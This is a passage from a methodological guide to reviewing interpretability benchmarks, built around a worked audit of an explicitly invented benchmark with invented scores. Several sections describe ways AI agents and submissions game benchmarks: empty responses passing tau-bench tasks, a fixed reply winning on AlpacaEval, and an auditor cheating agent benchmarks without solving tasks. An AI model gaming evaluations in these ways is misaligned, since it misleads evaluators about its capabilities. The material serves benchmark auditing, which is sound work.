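Without a shared test, developers choose their own metrics and the methods they compare against, which makes it easier to produce a flattering result. MIB was created partly because new methods usually came with evaluations designed specifically for them.

Shared tests have also exposed weak methods. On multiple-choice questions with Gemma 2 2B, MIB compared SAE latents with the individual numbers in the model's activations, using the same procedure to select from each. The latents averaged 73% accuracy and the raw numbers 84%. The latents did no better on MIB's other tasks, even though SAEs are meant to provide better units than raw activations. SAEBench likewise showed that developers could conclude little from better reconstruction. Chanin's audit was possible only because the field had agreed on a set of metrics that one person could test.

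These findings rely on large differences or on patterns across many SAEs, which leaderboards can detect. Small differences between neighbouring entries are much less informative, but developers usually cite them when they claim a new state of the art.

### Testing a ranking before relying on it

The easiest check is to compute an interval for each method's rank. The reviewer resamples the test items and training seeds many times, ranks the methods again each time, and reports the range that covers 95% of each method's ranks. Suppose methods A, B, C and D score 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.75, each with an independent standard error of 0.01. A would come first in only about 73% of repeats, and its interval would run from first to third. D would come last almost every time. The reviewer should therefore report A, B and C as tied, ahead of D. If the leaderboard has few tasks, the reviewer should resample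 the tasks as well.

New items should come from a source that the developers haven't used, and the reviewer should score every method on them once, after all the methods are final. In the example with 20 equal methods, the winner's score is expected to drop by 0.037 through luck alone. A much larger drop would suggest tuning, as long as the other methods' scores don't drop as far.

The ranking should also hold on models that nobody used in development. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR in Gemma 2 2B didn't appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for a fair test. That is plausible, so a model used for this check should be at least as capable as the ones on the leaderboard.

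Each method should get the same number of tuning attempts, because extra tuning alone can raise a method's score. Suppose that changing a method's settings moves its score at random with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 50 settings will score about 0.022 above average and the best of five about 0.012, so a method tuned with 50 attempts gains about 0.01 over one tuned with five. The developer should choose the settings on separate validation items.

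None of these checks can detect whether methods have been optimized for the benchmark at the expense of what it is meant to measure (Goodhart's law). Detecting that requires a task outside the suite, which can change the conclusion, as it does for sparse probing. In SAEBench, a classifier that uses a few SAE latents does better than one that uses the same number of raw activation values. But Chanin cites work in which classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations, including when data were scarce or labels were noisy. Someone who only wants an accurate classifier therefore has little reason to follow the SAEBench ranking.

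The reviewer could compare the leaderboard's ranking with the number of planted faults that auditors find using each method. This comparison needs enough methods, because the rank correlation must reach about 0.89 with six methods to be significant at the usual 5% level, but only about 0.65 with ten. As Schuff and colleagues recommend for any such metric, the reviewer should repeat the comparison as new methods arrive, because a correlation found among early entries may not hold for methods that developers have since optimised for the leaderboard.

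## A complete design review of one benchmark, with numbers

Gloss-200 is an invented benchmark with invented scores. Its builders pick 200 latents at random from one SAE. For each latent, an explainer reads 40 activating snippets of web text and writes a description. A scorer then uses the description to predict whether each of 100 other snippets activates the latent. Half of them do, and the scorer sees them one at a time, without marked tokens. The builders' own explainer gets a mean balanced accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The builders claim this score shows understanding of computations the model has learned.

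### Running the cheap tests first

The reviewer starts with the claim chain and the information table, which require only the code and the prompts. Reading the code can reveal serious faults. Chen found that delphi, an open-source pipeline for scoring descriptions, resets the same random seed before drawing the explainer's examples and again before drawing the test examples. The explainer had therefore seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every latent. Next, the reviewer runs rules that don't use the description, because they need no language model. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule beside every score.

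Each remaining test takes at least one scoring pass, which is 20,000 judgements for Gloss-200. The table lists the tests roughly in order of how much work they take, and gives each score's gain over guessing as a share of the builders' gain.

| Test | Extra work | Score | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explainer | None | 0.86 | 100% |
| Another latent's description | One scoring pass | 0.52 | 6% |
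| List of the five most frequent activating tokens | Counting tokens, one pass | 0.80 | 83% |
| Different scorer | One pass with another model | 0.82 | 89% |
| New text domain (legal contracts) | Running the target model on contracts, one pass | 0.71 | 58% |
| Descriptions from a random-weight model | Training an SAE, writing 200 descriptions, one pass | 0.78 | 78% |

The cheap tests go first because their results can make the expensive ones pointless. If another latent's description had scored 0.80, the scorer would hardly be using the descriptions, and there would be no reason to train another SAE until the builders had fixed that. The random-weight test comes last because it costs the most. But it is the only one in the table that directly tests the builders' claim, so the reviewer shouldn't drop it to save money.

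### A lead that is real but small

The token list and the random-weight model earn most of the gain:

$$\frac{0.80-0.50}{0.86-0.50} = \frac{0.30}{0.36} \approx 83\%, \qquad \frac{0.78-0.50}{0.86-0.50} = \frac{0.28}{0.36} \approx 78\%$$

The full explainer leads the token list by 0.06. Both describe the same 200 latents, so the reviewer can subtract one score from the other for each latent and measure how much the differences vary. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval is

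$$0.06 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.15}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.06 \pm 0.02$$

The lead is more than five standard errors above zero, so it is very unlikely to be luck, but it is small. The scorer gets about six more snippets right out of 100 with a full description than with a list of five tokens. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of latents and snippets, but not for the SAE's random seed, because the builders trained only one SAE.

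The random-weight comparison needs a different calculation because that model has its own SAE and its own latents. If scores vary between latents with a standard deviation of 0.12 in both models, the lead of 0.08 has a margin of error of about $1.96 \times 0.12 \times \sqrt{2/200} \approx 0.02$. Training the model therefore raises the score, though not by much.

### What each result does to each claim

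The builders make one claim, but readers may use the score to support others. The table covers the four claims from the start of the review and combines the two about practical use.

| Result | Descriptions predict activity | Descriptions reflect learned computation | Descriptions help predict behaviour or audit a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another latent's description, 0.52 | Supports it | No bearing | No bearing |
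| Token list, 0.80 | Leaves it standing, but shows that a simple list does most of the work | Weakens it | Sets a baseline that descriptions must beat |
| Different scorer, 0.82 | Supports it for a second reader | No bearing | Slight support |
| Legal contracts, 0.71 | Limits it to web text | Weakens it slightly | Warns against use on unfamiliar text |
| Random weights, 0.78 | No bearing | Removes most of the support | No bearing |

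The random-weight result makes the score of 0.86 poor evidence for the builders' claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

Two of the results need a follow-up test. Changing the scorer lowers the descriptions' score by 0.04, which is two-thirds of their lead over the token lists, so the reviewer should score the token lists with the second scorer as well. The lead is unchanged if they fall to 0.76, but shrinks to 0.02 if they stay at 0.80. To investigate the score of 0.71 on contracts, the reviewer can have the explainer write new descriptions from contract snippets and test them on other contract snippets. If the new descriptions score 0.86, the original ones were too narrow. If they also score 0.71, contracts may be harder for the scorer to judge.

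The claims about practical use remain untested, because no test involves the model's output or an auditor.

### The deliberate cheat

The baselines so far are real attempts at explanation with limited means. The reviewer also builds a deliberate cheat, an explainer designed only to score as high as the rules allow, then records its score and what rule would prevent it.

The reviewer should start with cheats that take almost no effort. *τ*-bench tests AI agents on customer service, and some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) submitted the same irrelevant reply to every instruction in AlpacaEval 2.0, where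 a language model compares answers, and got a win rate of 86.5%. The equivalents for Gloss-200 are an empty description and a single description for all 200 latents. Both score 0.50, so the reviewer moves on to the token list and adds one route at a time.

| Route added | Score | Rule that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| List of five tokens | 0.80 | None, since this is a fair baseline |
| List of 200 tokens with their usual neighbours | 0.84 | A limit of 30 words |
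| Quotations that recur in the test snippets | 0.88 | Splitting by document and removing near-copies |
| 50 rewordings per latent, keeping the one the public scorer handles best on practice snippets | 0.91 | A private scorer for the final result |

The cheat beats the builders' explainer by 0.05 and would come first on a leaderboard. Under all three new rules, the best version the reviewer can build scores 0.81. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call the difference the mislead gap:

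$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}} = 0.91 - 0.81 = 0.10$$

They calculate the gap only when a fair comparison score exists. In the five cases that had one, the gap ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. They also require evidence that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, that the entrant used it and that the score rose as a result. An unused shortcut could distort later scores, but it doesn't invalidate published ones. The reviewer should therefore also rescore the builders' explainer under the new rules, since it may have quoted recurring phrases even if nobody intended it to.

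A cheat used to test a benchmark should be limited to what a real entrant could do, since otherwise its score doesn't show whether real entrants could cheat. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor for benchmarks of AI agents in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* Its cheats must run the benchmark the official way and use only the information and actions available to an ordinary entrant. They got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task. That rate probably doesn't carry over to interpretability benchmarks, because an agent can often change files that the evaluator relies on, while an explainer for Gloss-200 submits only text.

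One round of patches to the ten benchmarks stopped almost all the original cheats from working. But when the auditor looked for new ones, the share of tasks it could cheat on had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds brought that share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. The reviewer of Gloss-200 should likewise rebuild the cheat after each new rule instead of rerunning the old one.

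These shortcuts can matter even if nobody is exploiting them yet. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that once a benchmark is popular, people and models will find the easiest way to raise the score. The essay recommends looking for it before release and reports that one project rethought its evaluation after simply asking a coding agent to find shortcuts. This is less of a concern for a benchmark that its builders will use once and never publish, so an hour spent on the cheat may be enough.

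### From results to a verdict

The reviewer can choose between three levels of severity, and should set the thresholds before seeing the results:

- **Narrow the claim.** The scores are sound but support less than the builders say. The scores stay and the wording changes.
- **Repair the benchmark.** An entrant can raise the score without explaining the model any better, and a new rule or new items would prevent it. The builders publish no rankings until they have made the repair and rerun the tests.
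- **Withdraw the benchmark.** The score hardly depends on the explanations, or fixing the fault would amount to building a new benchmark.

For Gloss-200, the reviewer decided in advance to recommend withdrawal if descriptions of other latents produced more than half of the gain, which means a score above 0.68. Those descriptions scored 0.52, so the reviewer recommends narrowing the claim now and repairing the benchmark before opening a leaderboard. The results support the narrower claim that the explainer's descriptions help a language model pick out activating snippets of web text, slightly better than a list of five tokens does.

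A fault can affect the level of a score without affecting rankings. Chen compared one scorer's results on snippets centred on the strongest activity with its results on text cut at random positions. Scores were higher on the centred snippets for 44 of 49 latents, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, and a test planned in advance did not show that centring had changed the ranking. The two sets of text also differed in length and composition, and Chen had no known case of reordering to check whether the test could detect one. These results are a reason to correct claims about how high the scores are, but only weak evidence for or against the rankings.

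### Repairs and what they cost

Rewording the claim takes an afternoon and no computation. The word limit requires one scoring pass for each explainer. Splitting by document also requires drawing new snippets and writing new descriptions. A private scorer creates ongoing work because the organisers have to run every submission themselves. The rules also have drawbacks. For example, a 30-word limit penalises an accurate description of a complicated latent.

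These repairs don't address the token list's 83% score. To address it, the builders have to change the latents. Suppose 140 of the 200 latents respond to only a few tokens, and the other 60 respond to many.

| Latents | Full explainer | Token list | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 with few tokens | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 60 with many tokens | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| All 200 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

A new set of 200 latents of the second kind would have a lower average score but test descriptions much better. The token list would achieve only $0.09/0.29$, or 31%, of the gain. The new set would require another 200 descriptions and a scoring pass for every baseline, and the benchmark would no longer represent the whole SAE.

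The builders should select these latents by how widely their activity spreads across tokens, measured on separate text. Removing the latents on which the token list did well would also remove its lucky results, so its score would rise again on new snippets. In an extreme example from shash42, a model fails 30% of items purely by chance and the builder keeps only those items. That model scores 0% at launch, but an equally good new model would be expected to score 70%.

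The builders also have to repeat the random-weight test on latents with a similar spread. If the random-weight model still scored 0.70, it would achieve 69% of the gain, and the original claim would still have little support. Even a low score wouldn't show how the latents affect the model's output. The builders need an intervention score to measure that, and adding one would be the repair that takes the most work.

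If the builders care more about the latents than about the explainers, they could do without descriptions. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out that choices in generating explanations can influence the scores. It proposes alternatives that use the activations directly, such as intruder detection, in which a judge tries to spot the text that doesn't belong with the others.

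### A one-page report

The report should let a reader check the verdict without reading the whole review.

| Field | Entry for Gloss-200 |
|---|---|
| Claim submitted | The score shows understanding of learned computation |
| Claim supported | Descriptions help a language model pick out activating snippets of web text |
| Score and floor | 0.86, with guessing at 0.50 |
| Best simple baseline | Token list, 0.80 (83% of the gain); lead 0.06 ± 0.02 |
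| Best null baseline | Random-weight model, 0.78 (78% of the gain) |
| Changed conditions | Second scorer 0.82, legal contracts 0.71 |
| Deliberate cheat | 0.91, falling to 0.81 under three new rules |
| Not tested | Effects on the model's output, use by auditors, other SAEs |
| Verdict | Narrow the claim now; repair before opening a leaderboard |
| Next review | When the items, rules or scorer change, or a much stronger explainer appears |
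| Reviewer | Name, hours spent, ties to the builders |

An appendix should explain how the builders chose the explainer's snippets, since Paulo and colleagues found that this choice affects the scores.

The "not tested" row is the easiest to leave out. Two benchmarks include a self-assessment against the checklist that Zhu and colleagues published. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking work, states that it satisfies all the relevant criteria and adds some supporting details. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) names its main gap, the lack of a baseline from human researchers. Naming the gap is more useful, because readers then know which conclusion to avoid.

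### Review schemes for benchmarks in general

Gloss-200 could do well under some published review schemes even if its main claim were unsupported. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scores benchmarks on 46 criteria, from defining the tested concept to providing a contact person. Each criterion earns 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, and an average of 10 indicates a reasonably good benchmark. One criterion asks for the score of random performance. Gloss-200 reports this as 0.50, but the criterion doesn't require a test on a random-weight model. Reuel and colleagues leave construct validity to experts in each field, and they discuss resistance to gaming but don't score it. Their scheme is better at finding basic omissions. Of the 24 benchmarks they reviewed, 14 reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty.

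*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a severity scale. Its scheme, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 ways to reduce the risk. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1, in four bands from "marginally degraded" to "catastrophic". Risk is severity times likelihood. For instance, unlimited test runs have a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. Restricting the runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gets credit for the 0.56 reduction.

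These numbers are expert estimates, whereas the reviewer of Gloss-200 measured how far each shortcut raised the score. BenchRisk covers more risks, including whether users understand the charts. But it adds up the points within each of five dimensions, so several small precautions can offset a serious fault. It also reports each benchmark's lowest dimension score, which helps. WinoGrande, a common-sense test, averages 51 out of 100 but gets only 4 for how well it will last. When five reviewers scored the same benchmark, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.53. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between their scores and BetterBench's, so a good result under one scheme is little evidence of a good result under the other.

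Zhu and colleagues' checklist is closer to the reasoning used for Gloss-200. It requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and that the scoring correctly identifies success. A token list that scores 0.80 would be a clear warning that a benchmark may not meet the first requirement. Zhu and colleagues found violations of each requirement in seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed. Wang and colleagues' checklist has 30 questions and includes adversarial tests before release. *BenchBrowser* (2026) retrieves individual test items relevant to a stated use so that a reviewer can judge how well they cover it.

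Most of these schemes end in a score or a list of faults. Bean and colleagues also judge which claims the benchmark supports in their worked example, a review of the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. They conclude that it is generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics questions, but that readers need more clarity when builders extend the claim to logical reasoning, which is much the same verdict as "narrow the claim".

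### What a review cannot find

A review tests only the threats that somebody lists, but two reviewers working separately can estimate how many they both missed. Suppose one lists 12 threats, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. If each reviewer's chance of finding a threat doesn't depend on whether the other found it, the estimated total is $12 \times 10/8 = 15$. Together they listed 14, which suggests they missed about one. But reviewers who have read the same papers tend to overlook the same threats, so the true total is probably higher.

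The review also can't show how much higher a stronger explainer would score, because the Gloss-200 results don't establish the highest score a description can reach. If a perfect description would score 1.00, the builders' explainer has covered 0.06 of the 0.20 between the token list's score and that maximum, or 30%. If the snippets are too short for any description to score above 0.88, it has covered 0.06 of 0.08, or 75%.

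A stronger explainer might also find a shortcut that the reviewer's cheat didn't use, so 0.81 is a lower limit on what cheating can achieve under the new rules. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating an audit whenever the tasks, agents or scoring change, because a stronger agent can find shortcuts that earlier ones didn't use.
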